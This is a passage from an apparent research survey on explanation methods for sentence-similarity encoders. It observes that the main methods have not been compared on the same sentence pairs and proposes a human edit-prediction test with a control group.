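Also, no published study seems to have applied the main kinds of explanation (word-pair tables, question lists, sparse features and meaning graphs) to the same sentence pairs and tested them in the same way. Ramamurthy and colleagues compared word-based explanations with analogies, and Vasileiou and Eberle compared three ways of scoring word pairs. Opitz and colleagues' toolkit contains three families of methods, but in their paper they use word pairs to study translations and stop words, and meaning graphs to study human ratings. They say they plan studies with people.

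The methods are hard to compare directly because they produce different kinds of output. Linguists can mark matching words but not the correct strengths of 32 sparse features, and cognitive load is measured by counting shared answers, which makes little sense for a word-pair table. Some methods also explain a new encoder's score instead of the original encoder's.

A fairer test would be to have people predict the effect of an edit. They could see a pair of texts, its score and one kind of explanation, then guess whether replacing "kitten" with "teapot" or swapping two names would raise or lower the original encoder's score. A control group would see only the texts and the score. Running the encoder on the edited texts would give the right answers, so nobody would have to decide in advance what makes an explanation good. Given the impossibility theorems, people shown some kinds of attribution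 may guess no better than the control group.
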